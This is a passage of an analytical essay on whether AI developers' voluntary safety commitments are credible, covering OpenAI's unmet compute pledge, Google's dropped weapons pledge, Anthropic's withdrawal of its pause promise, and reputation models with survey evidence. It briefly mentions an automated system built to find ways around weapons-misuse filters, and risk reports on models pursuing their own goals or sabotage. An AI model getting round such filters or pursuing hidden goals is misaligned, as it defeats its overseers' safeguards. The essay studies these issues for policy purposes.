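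Rivals' behaviour may have encouraged that expectation, since a company is less likely to lose customers or staff over a missed deadline if its competitors miss theirs too. OpenAI had released its Deep Research tool that February and published the safety report 22 days later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had still not published a report when the parliamentarians' letter appeared at the end of August.

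### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. It said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. The number made the promise look unusually concrete, and the expense of computing power made it look like a costly signal.

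Less than a year later, both leaders of the team had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received close to 20%. The team got much less, from the ordinary quarterly budget, and OpenAI's leadership routinely rejected its requests for more chips. According to a summary by Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

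The promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the total in the fourth year. On the last reading, a team receiving 1% to 2% might have been on schedule, and OpenAI would have until July 2027 to deliver the rest. That reading became hard to take seriously when OpenAI disbanded the team, although the company could in principle spend the promised amount on alignment research elsewhere. To check whether it does, outsiders would need a breakdown of its computing power by purpose.

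OpenAI did not respond when Kahn asked for comment. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote when he left that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied publicly with a general promise to "keep elevating our safety work", and proposed to concentrate on testing models under development.

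Leike's account is the most direct evidence of commercial pressure in any of these three cases, because he saw the decisions from inside. Office politics is another possible explanation for his team's chip shortage. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with him, had voted to fire Altman in November 2023. Five sources said the shortage got worse after Altman returned, because the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the trouble had existed from the beginning, which fits the commercial explanation better. Both explanations could be true, since it is easier to take chips for products from a team without a powerful advocate.

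OpenAI nevertheless came first in the White House study, which gave it the point for advancing safety research. The point was reasonable, because OpenAI had published such research and the study did not score the 20% pledge. But a customer or recruit who looked only at that score would not have learned about the shortfall.

### Kept, missed, revised or dropped

The Seoul commitments allow companies' approaches to "evolve", provided that the companies announce the changes and give their reasons. This is a useful standard: a developer has revised a commitment openly if a reader can tell from its announcement what it used to promise, what it promises now and why. If the reader has to find an old copy of the commitment to discover what was removed, the developer has dropped it without notice.

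| Commitment | Outcome | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories: publish a safety framework by the February 2025 summit in France | Kept by at least seven of the original sixteen | Publishing a framework is much easier than following it |
| Google: report on its models and explain the role of outside testers | Missed for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then partly made good | The text sets no deadline, and Google denies any breach |
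| OpenAI: 20% of its 2023 computing power for alignment research | Missed, according to people familiar with the team | Nobody agreed how to measure it, and the four years end in July 2027 |
| Anthropic: pause if its safeguards are inadequate | Revised openly in February 2026 | Openness about the change doesn't replace the lost promise |
| Google: no AI for weapons | Dropped without notice in February 2025 | Google announced its new principles on the same day |

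Publishing a safety framework is the clearest success in the table, and it was also the easiest commitment to keep. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, wrote from the summit in Paris that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had just launched or updated frameworks. Anthropic already had one. The commitment had a deadline, and anyone could check whether a company had published, so any company that missed it would have stood out. Google published its updated framework on the day it removed the weapons list, and in the same blog post.

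Google's weapons pledge is the hardest to classify. The company gave reasons for its new principles, but its blog post never described what had changed. A reader who had not seen the 2018 page would have learned that Google now had three tenets, but nothing about weapons. Someone who counts the post as notice could still call it an open revision.

If a developer kept a promise that hurt its business, that would be better evidence of its credibility than any number of published frameworks. The best candidate is Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 to drop its restrictions on military use. OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models may be another. Google's withdrawal from the drone contest also shows restraint at some sacrifice, though by then no public promise required it.

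### Why the record is a biased sample

Newspapers cover broken promises much more readily than kept ones. Suppose developers have made 100 commitments and kept 80, and the press reports half of the broken ones but only one in forty of the kept ones. A reader who relies on the news will see ten broken promises and two kept ones, and will conclude that developers break five promises out of six, when they break one in five.

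Counting every commitment produces the opposite error, because many have never required the developer to give anything up. The Seoul signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. A developer whose models stay below those thresholds keeps this promise without holding anything back. OpenAI's strictest rules also applied to no model until it classified Astra as Critical in September 2026. If 60 of the 80 kept promises in the example had required no sacrifice so far, the developers would have faced a real choice only 40 times and kept their word in half of those cases. Credibility depends on what a developer does when keeping a commitment requires a sacrifice, so 50% is a better starting estimate than 80%.

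These numbers are invented, and nobody has a reliable count of the real ones. Any count must also miss some broken promises. OpenAI's shortfall became public only because people familiar with the team spoke anonymously to a reporter. Departing employees had signed agreements that let the company take back their vested equity if they criticised it. Altman said that he hadn't known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork. But while such a clause is in force, the people best placed to report a broken promise could lose their equity for doing so.

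How specific a promise is also matters, because a developer can more easily break a promise if nobody can show that it has done so. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments set a specific goal, define what evidence would show that a company had met it, and require the company to report its progress, for instance after six months. OpenAI's pledge had a number but no agreed way to measure it, and Google's reporting promise had no date. Even without a track record for a particular developer, an observer can at least check a new commitment for these gaps.

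## What happened when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause?

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew the policy's best-known promise, in place since 2023, to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. The company had never paused under that promise, and it withdrew the promise before having to decide whether to keep it. That same week, it was refusing the Pentagon's demand to lift its restrictions on military use.

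### The promise before 2026

Anthropic built the first policy around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which matched degrees of danger with sets of safeguards. ASL-3, for example, was mainly meant to stop people with modest skills and resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. The 2023 policy said that if Anthropic became able to build a model before it had the matching safeguards, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). Williams and Freund found that this version made only a narrow exception for rivals, under which Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

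Anthropic still called version 2 of the policy, from October 2024, a public commitment, but a footnote made its escape clause much wider. The first version had required something close to a global emergency. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little risk. If it used the clause, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own systems, and "invest significantly in making a case to the U.S. government" for regulation.

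Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped that promise on March 31, 2025, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". On May 14, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated employees. Later that month, it activated its ASL-3 safeguards with ASL-4 still largely undefined, and critics accused it of breaking its promise.

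Anthropic records both changes in the policy's change log and gives its reasons, so it revised these commitments more openly than Google did its weapons pledge. But it loosened two requirements within about two months of having to meet them. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the 2026 rewrite, wrote that some people had expected ASL-3 to stop even technical staff with authorised access to the model weights, which he called unrealistic in the time available. He may be right, but this also means that Anthropic loosened a standard when it was close to having to meet it and could see how hard that would be.

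### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations, and both depend on its rivals. The first is when it has a clear lead. The second is when every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, in which case Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which seems the most likely case.

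Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals had nothing equivalent. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do, or if it is far enough ahead. Mowshowitz points out that the old clause let Anthropic follow another developer across a dangerous threshold, whereas now it may cross first.

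| Version | Anthropic's promise about pausing | Effect of rivals' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause or delay whenever safeguards fall behind | Exception only for an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | May lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Delay only in two situations | Stronger safeguards depend on a clear lead or on careful rivals |
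| 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | Same, with a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause | Same |

The company also turned some of its requirements for future models into recommendations to the industry. One was to protect the weights of its most dangerous models against theft by states, a standard the research institute RAND calls Security Level 4. Another was to make a full argument for safety once AI could automate a good deal of AI research.

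That last change came at a convenient time. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that it was becoming harder to be confident. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold and kept only a much higher one, for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. However, Anthropic had already promised to publish sabotage risk reports for all frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and these cover some of what an affirmative case would have covered.

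Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. It still had to maintain its ASL-3 protections, employ an officer responsible for the policy, give staff an anonymous way to report violations, and pay for a yearly outside check of whether it had followed its own procedures. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns, which matters given OpenAI's history with such agreements.

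The main addition was the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report must describe the main threats, the evidence about Anthropic's models and the state of its safeguards, and explain why the benefits of proceeding justify the remaining risk. The reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic may still argue that the danger is acceptable because other developers create much of it anyway. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. In those cases, if Anthropic also judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

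Under version 3.0, an outside expert had to review a report only if it covered a "highly capable" model and Anthropic had redacted so much that the public couldn't assess its conclusions. Anthropic decided whether each condition was met, although employees who saw the unredacted version could object. The company has to report its progress toward the non-binding goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap.

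### Anthropic's case

In its announcement, Anthropic said the old policy had done some good. It had pushed the company to build better filters against weapons misuse, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months. But Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too. That hadn't happened, partly because nobody could tell when a model had crossed a threshold.

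Biology shows how hard it is to establish whether a model is dangerous. Once Anthropic's models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Passing didn't show that the risk was high, since making a weapon also takes practical skill. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist before they finish. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, but a risk that a company can't rule out gives a government little reason to restrain an entire industry.

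Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped. It complained that government policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth, and that safety had yet to gain "meaningful traction at the federal level" in the United States. The higher levels of Anthropic's own safety policy might also require safeguards that no company could build alone. RAND describes its top standard, Security Level 5, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose and preferred to change the policy openly before reaching those levels.

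Karnofsky went further than the company, saying he was glad of the change and took significant responsibility for it. He had been pushing for it since February 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so his interest in the company's success is personal as well as professional. His main argument was that people who write rigid commitments years in advance often choose the wrong ones, and that a company bound by the wrong commitment does less for safety than it could.

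Karnofsky's best example is security. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic put a lot of effort into protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave its systems at once. Karnofsky thought this was a reasonable bet, but worried that the company had neglected many duller improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks. The goals at the next level were so far out of reach that staff could either try long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline never came. Protecting weights against state attackers would have required a pause of possibly several years, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years.

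The prospect of a pause also affected how the company judged its own models. Karnofsky described enormous pressure to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, or that safeguards were on track, because the opposite conclusion could badly damage the company. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. But his account of the pressure deserves more weight than his general praise of the new policy, because he saw the process and was admitting something against the company's interest.

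I find his account of motivation less convincing.

The old policy's clearest success was its defences against people who try to trick a model into helping with weapons. These came from a requirement that Anthropic had to meet before it could release its models. Karnofsky argues that the requirement worked because everyone at the company knew that leaders had publicly declared the goal, and that embarrassment and poor performance reviews can still motivate people. He may be right, but Anthropic had both the public goal and the threat of a delayed release at the time, and nobody can tell from one case which of them led to the defences.

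### Did competition prompt the change?

Karnofsky denied that recent events had prompted the rewrite. He didn't think that current models posed a high risk of catastrophe, and he considered the poor prospects for regulation nothing new. He thought Anthropic was mainly correcting design flaws. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, put more emphasis on competition. In remarks to TIME that Mowshowitz quotes, he said Anthropic had felt that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He also denied that the company was making a U-turn.

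These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Karnofsky denied that the problem was new, but the design flaw he described exists only because of competition. A promise to pause for years would be far less damaging if every rival had to pause as well. Anthropic wrote in the new policy that the change was "driven by a collective action problem". It conceded that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful developers set the pace, had "not yet arisen". Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how favourable the environment for policy and coordination would be.

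The dates partly support Karnofsky. Drake Thomas, another employee, said staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, so the commercial boom of 2026 can't have started the process. But the boom might have helped to finish it, since the board approved the changes only "very recently", according to Mowshowitz.

Anthropic published version 2.2 in May 2025, months after that discussion began, and again called the policy a public commitment. Companies can't announce every idea they discuss, and a draft may never be adopted. But for about a year, outsiders relied on a promise that the person working most closely on it wanted to replace.

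### What people thought Anthropic had promised

Critics mainly objected to how Anthropic and its staff had described the policy before changing it. In 2023, when someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy committed the company in a way it could not later back out of. He says some also told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers.

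Hubinger answers that he was describing where the policy drew its lines and never claimed that the lines couldn't move. His words can be read that way, though a reader in 2023 would probably have inferred a firmer commitment. Habryka's other evidence is his own memory of private conversations, and he has long criticised the company. But the policy contained the words "we commit to pause", so his account is easy to believe.

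Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies global risks from AI, asked Anthropic what it had gained from this impression. He claimed the company and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary promises at a time when governments might have considered stricter regulation. He thought the commitments might also have helped attract investors, but said he couldn't confirm it.

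Thomas conceded that Anthropic's general tone, much of the first policy and many employees' statements had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than the company now held, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement", including on his part. He agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment, and expected that people had used it to brush off critics, though he thought Hubinger's comment was a bad example. He disputed the point about regulation, because he believed the voluntary commitments were meant to show lawmakers what they could later require. He declined to comment on fundraising. He also felt something like grief for the spirit of the first version, though he considered version 3.0 an improvement.

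Nobody has measured how much Anthropic gained from the promise. Karnofsky said he was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of people making important plans because of it, and a count of such people would help to measure the gain. But an employee has admitted that the policy helped with recruitment, which is good evidence that Anthropic got at least part of the benefit of being believed (*B* in the signalling model) without later pausing.

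An older dispute made the reaction worse. Several people in the AI safety community say Anthropic employees assured them the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, meaning it would keep up with the best models but not surpass them. Ruben Bloom recalls hearing this in 2022 as a reason to worry less. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was clearly at the frontier, and it maintained that it had never made such a promise.

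The evidence for the frontier promise is much weaker than for the promise to pause. Habryka concedes that most of it is private and looks ambiguous from outside, and people may have turned a vague intention into a promise as they repeated it. Mowshowitz allows for this, but argues that Anthropic knew what people believed and that some were making career decisions because of it, and did nothing to correct them. If Habryka remembers correctly, when he complained about the unwritten frontier promise, Anthropic employees tried to reassure him by pointing to the Responsible Scaling Policy as the explicit commitment he should hold them to.

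### Three options, and a few more

GovAI researchers Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later warmed to it. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, but by its own account it would then have lost its place at the frontier and its ability to do useful safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, but then it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. The third option was to drop the promise, explain why, and offer something in return. They prefer this one because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise that a company won't keep.

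The comparison is fair to the first option only if the pause would be very long. Protecting model weights against a determined state might take years, and Karnofsky is probably right that no company would wait that long alone. But fixing a weak filter or finishing an evaluation might take weeks. Anthropic has enough cash to survive a delay of some months, so it could have replaced the old promise with one that was less impressive but much easier to believe. It could have promised to pause for up to a fixed period while it tried to repair a failed safeguard, and to publish its reasons if it then went ahead anyway.

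The case against the second option also has a flaw. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can still argue that its models add little to a danger that exists anyway, so it still has a temptation to understate that extra risk. The temptation is probably weaker, since a bad assessment no longer leads automatically to a pause. But the old escape clause required a particular rival to do something dangerous first, and using it would have been a public event. Williams and Freund acknowledge that if Anthropic admits to unacceptable risk in a Risk Report while defending deployment, it won't provoke the same reaction as breaking a promise to pause.

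Karnofsky considered a version of the second option, in which Anthropic would have prepared the new policy and published it only when it needed the escape clause. He said this wouldn't obviously have been wrong. But he feared that staff would have had to follow two incompatible plans in the meantime, and that a last-minute change would teach other developers to scrap their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. The second worry is a strong reason to act early. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke its promises, but he also credits it for saying so before it would have had to break them in practice.

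Anthropic could have combined the third option with firmer promises elsewhere. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or spending for the Roadmap's goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Neither would have required Anthropic to stop while its rivals continued. They add that if competition is really the obstacle, the company ought to campaign harder for regulation than it had. Competition is a weaker excuse for not making these more limited promises than for refusing to promise a pause of several years.

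### The new policy since February

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then, and as of December 2, 2026, it still listed version 3.4, from July, as current. Some of the revisions tightened the policy. In April the company made explicit that it remained free to pause in circumstances the policy doesn't cover, and the current text adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so. Because this is a statement of intent, nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it. A second update in April was more substantive because it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

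Other revisions went the opposite way. Version 3.0 had promised unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. In July, Anthropic reduced this to at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted version for the rest, because the company was growing and some information was very sensitive. That reason is plausible, but the policy relies on employees to object if the public version hides too much, and Anthropic cut the number who could do so less than five months after making the promise. This is a small example of what Habryka had predicted when he objected to employees calling the new measures commitments.

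The Roadmap has produced some results. By April, Anthropic had launched the ambitious security research projects it had promised and completed an internal report on data retention, both fairly easy goals. A harder goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records this as completed on October 6, nearly three months early. Anthropic had been only moderately confident of reaching the goal when it set it. The company judged its own success, but this is some evidence that a company can get difficult work done under a non-binding goal. The October Roadmap also includes a plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development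 Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Outside review has been more revealing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and worked with Karnofsky on the original idea of such policies, examined part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic let an outsider see confidential material and then publicly question one of its most important judgements, which the old policy never required.

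Readers can't check that disagreement themselves, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from what METR published. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. The review is still useful because METR could report its main conclusions freely and describe the kind of evidence that was missing, but the public has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

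Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on its current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it didn't think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both can be true. The distinction may matter because an outside review is automatically required only for reports on a *model* that crosses the threshold. On a literal reading, the company could meet the threshold without any of its models triggering a review, and would then have to commission a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asked.

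The old policy had a very similar threshold. If it had still been in force, Anthropic would have had to pause, use its escape clause or find a reason to say that it hadn't crossed the threshold. The November announcement fits Karnofsky's theory that the company would report danger more honestly once an honest answer no longer forced a pause. But Anthropic also had other reasons to be honest, since METR had just raised the issue in public and a misleading statement to investors can lead to lawsuits. The determination didn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The company delayed training its next model later that month, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presented the company's measures as voluntary.

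### Was the change right, and should it lower trust?

People arguing about version 3.0 were often answering different questions. Karnofsky wanted readers to judge whether the new policy was better than the old one, without presuming that it is bad to loosen a commitment. The critics mostly wanted to know what the change revealed about Anthropic. Habryka answered both questions. He thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for having made the promise.

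Anthropic had good reason to drop an open-ended promise that could have required it to stop for years while its rivals continued. It had much less reason to drop every general promise to wait, including for short periods, and could have replaced the old promise with a narrower one.

The second question depends on how often a reliable developer would have done the same thing. Suppose an observer had thought there was a 50% chance that Anthropic was the kind of developer that keeps expensive promises. Even that kind sometimes drops a badly designed promise, say 20% of the time in these circumstances, while a less reliable developer drops it 80% of the time. After the change, the observer should put the chance that Anthropic is reliable at

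(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%.

An observer who started at 10% would fall to just under 3%, a much smaller drop in percentage points than for one who started at 50%. This helps explain why Williams and Freund, who had never expected Anthropic to pause, were less troubled than people who had believed the promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever put any faith in it. If both kinds of developer would have dropped the promise equally often, neither observer's estimate would change. Karnofsky's view comes close to this, since he thinks almost any sensible company would have wanted to change the policy.

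The way Anthropic made the change counts in its favour. It announced the new policy, gave detailed reasons and kept its existing safeguards, whereas an unreliable developer might have waited until the promise was about to delay a profitable model. The evidence against it comes mostly from before the change, when employees described the promise as binding and the company let people keep believing this while it discussed a replacement. A reliable developer could have made a bad promise, but it would have tried harder to correct the belief that it was binding.

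Observers also need to decide which of Anthropic's promises to trust less now. Thomas maintains that the company follows its published policies while they are in force, and there is some support for this. In 2024 Anthropic voluntarily disclosed several small lapses, including a set of evaluations finished three days late. That record is a reason to believe it will publish its next Risk Report on time, but little reason to believe it will leave a rule unchanged once the rule becomes very expensive, which a promise to pause depended on.

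## Why is credibility hard to recover after a commitment is weakened?

When a developer weakens a safety commitment, it may face an audience cost, the penalty that observers impose on someone who publicly commits and then backs down. People may also give its next promise less weight. Even if the developer restores the original commitment word for word, readers who believed it the first time will wonder how long it will last.

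These losses often occur together, but either can occur without the other. If a company's customers don't mind a change to its safety policy, the company incurs almost no audience cost, yet a researcher considering a job there may decide that the rest of the policy is less reliable than she thought. Conversely, employees may protest loudly against a concession they fully expected, punishing the company without changing their opinion of it. Anger tends to fade with time, but people need new evidence before they change a belief about what a company will do under pressure.

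### The chain store and its rivals

Economists have used Reinhard Selten's chain-store puzzle to study how such beliefs form. A chain store faces a series of local rivals, say twenty, one town at a time. Each rival decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain can share the market and earn nothing in that town, or start a price war and lose 1. If the rival stays away, the chain earns more than 1. A rival that opens gains 0.5 if the chain shares the market and loses 0.5 if the chain fights.

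Selten showed that the chain can't frighten off later rivals by fighting in the first few towns if everybody knows these payoffs, although common sense suggests it could. In the twentieth town there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain will share the market. The nineteenth rival knows that a fight in its town would not change what happens in the twentieth, so it expects the chain to share in the nineteenth too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival opens a shop.

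Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, changed one assumption by letting the rivals suspect that the chain might be tough, meaning that it would rather fight than share the market. If rivals think there is even a 10% chance of this, an ordinary chain gains by acting tough, because a price war costs it 1 while a surrender would bring in every later rival. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, the first seventeen of the twenty rivals stay away, although each thinks the chain is probably ordinary. The eighteenth enters, and an ordinary chain fights it one time in three. If the last two rivals see a fight, they raise their estimate that the chain is tough from 10% to 25%, but if they see the chain share the market, their estimate drops to zero and stays there.

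Milgrom and Roberts (1982) similarly conclude in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that a money-losing price war in one town can still be rational, because the reputation it creates deters later entrants.

A developer with a safety commitment faces its own series of challengers. A large customer wants a filter removed, then an investor wants a faster release, then a ministry wants different terms. Taken alone, each refusal hurts the developer, but it also makes the next request less likely. After one concession, everyone still waiting to ask knows that the developer will give in under enough pressure. Ten earlier refusals don't undo this, because an ordinary company protecting its reputation would have refused those requests too.

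A concession is less final than the model implies. Kreps and Wilson's tough chain never gives in, so a chain that gives in must be ordinary. They concede that the beliefs they assign after an unexpected surrender are "somewhat arbitrary". In their example, rivals start out thinking there is a 10% chance that the chain is tough. At the start, the ordinary chain prefers fighting if giving in would lower that estimate below one in sixteen, or about 6%. The theory can therefore hold even if a single surrender doesn't destroy a reputation completely.

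In theory, reputation is also worth less when fewer challengers remain. A developer that expects the next two years to decide the AI race has few later challengers to deter, so it will be tempted to weaken its commitments near the end, when its models are most capable and those commitments matter most.

### What a single breach does to belief

Real promise-keepers sometimes break promises, for good reasons and bad ones. Suppose an observer is 70% sure that a developer is a promise-keeper. Keepers break 10% of their costly promises, and other developers break 60% of theirs. If the developer then breaks one, the observer should put the chance that it is a keeper at

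(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 28%.

Before the breach, the observer thought there was a 75% chance that the developer would keep its next costly promise (90% if it was a keeper, 40% if it wasn't). After it, the observer thinks the chance is 54%, even if the developer reissues the broken promise in identical language.

The developer can recover by keeping promises that require it to give up something it wants very much. Keepers do so 90% of the time and others 40% of the time, so each kept promise multiplies the odds that the developer is a keeper by 2.25. The observer's confidence rises from 28% to 47% after one kept promise, 66% after two and 82% after three, so it takes three to get back to 70%. The developer can't arrange these occasions at will. If one arises each year, recovery takes three years, and another breach in that time would undo most of it.

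Keeping promises that are easy to keep does little to restore credibility. Suppose reliable developers keep such promises 99% of the time and other developers keep them 95% of the time. Each kept promise then multiplies the odds that a developer is reliable by only 1.04, and the developer must keep 44 in a row to restore the observer's confidence to 70%. A company that promised quarterly safety reports and published each one on time would need eleven years.

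These results depend heavily on the share of keepers who would have broken the promise in the same circumstances, set at 10% above. A good reason for the breach raises that share. In the table below, other developers still break the promise 60% of the time, and later promises are the ordinary costly kind.

| Share of keepers who would have broken this promise | Confidence after the breach | Costly promises needed to return to 70% |
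|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 6 |
| 10% | 28% | 3 |
| 30% | 54% | 1 |
| 60% | 70% | 0 |

Much of the argument about Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause was really about which row it belonged in.

A good reason for weakening a commitment can be just as useful to a developer that already wanted to weaken it. If the circumstances raise the keepers' rate to 30% but also raise the others' rate from 60% to 90%, the observer ends up at 44% instead of 54%. "Our rivals are racing ahead" is such a reason because nearly every developer can give it at nearly any time. A developer has a more persuasive reason if it discovers that its test measured the wrong thing and can show the results.

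A developer that has lost trust can also make its next promise more believable by attaching a bigger penalty to breaking it, such as contractual damages or a bond that the company forfeits. With confidence at 28%, the observer would again see a 75% chance of the developer keeping a costly promise if the penalty made unreliable developers keep theirs 69% of the time instead of 40%. But the developer's general reputation would recover more slowly. Because unreliable developers would also keep most of their promises, the observer would learn less from each kept promise, and would need to see seven instead of three before confidence returned to 70%.

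### Experiments on backing down

These figures are based on the assumption that people notice a broken promise and draw sensible conclusions from it. Most experiments that test this assumption come from research on international crises, where a leader threatens to use force and then doesn't.

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) used survey experiments to produce the first direct evidence of audience costs. Respondents read about a foreign country invading its neighbour. In one version, the American president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In others, he threatened to intervene and then backed down. His approval was 16 percentage points lower when he backed down, and because American troops stayed home in both cases, the difference measured the effect of the empty threat. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, 72% cited the president's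 inconsistency. The loss of approval was greater when he had escalated further before backing down, and it was especially clear among politically active citizens.

Safety commitments are often promises not to do something, such as release a model without adequate safeguards. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) tested a promise of that kind in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, an online experiment with 2,226 people. It included a scenario in which a president says the country will stay out of a conflict and then sends troops. Some respondents were also told that the president had changed course after receiving new information about the national interest, and that military experts agreed with him. About 370 people read each version.

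| What the president said | What he did | Approval | Approval if he had new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | – |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | 53% | – |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

Breaking the threat lost the president 22 points compared with a president who had stayed out all along, and breaking the promise to stay out lost him 12. When there was new information, the president who withdrew his threat did 14 points better than one who had never made it. The president who broke his promise to stay out did only 2 points worse than one who had promised to go in, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

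The evidence that leaders gain approval by changing course is weaker than the evidence that a good explanation spares them punishment. Levy and colleagues took the idea of a gain from a 2012 experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, in which 39% approved of a president who backed down after receiving new information and 33% approved of one who had stayed out from the start. That difference was not statistically significant. A good explanation therefore seems to remove most or all of the penalty, and may occasionally leave a leader more popular than staying out would have.

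A developer's own explanations would probably help less. The story presented the new information and the experts' agreement to respondents as facts, whereas people who read a company's blog post have to decide whether to believe it, and they know that the company gains if they do. In a follow-up, Levy and colleagues tested new intelligence and expert agreement separately and found that each reduced the penalty, intelligence slightly more. This is mildly encouraging for a developer that can publish what it has learned, and it suggests that endorsements can't fully replace the evidence.

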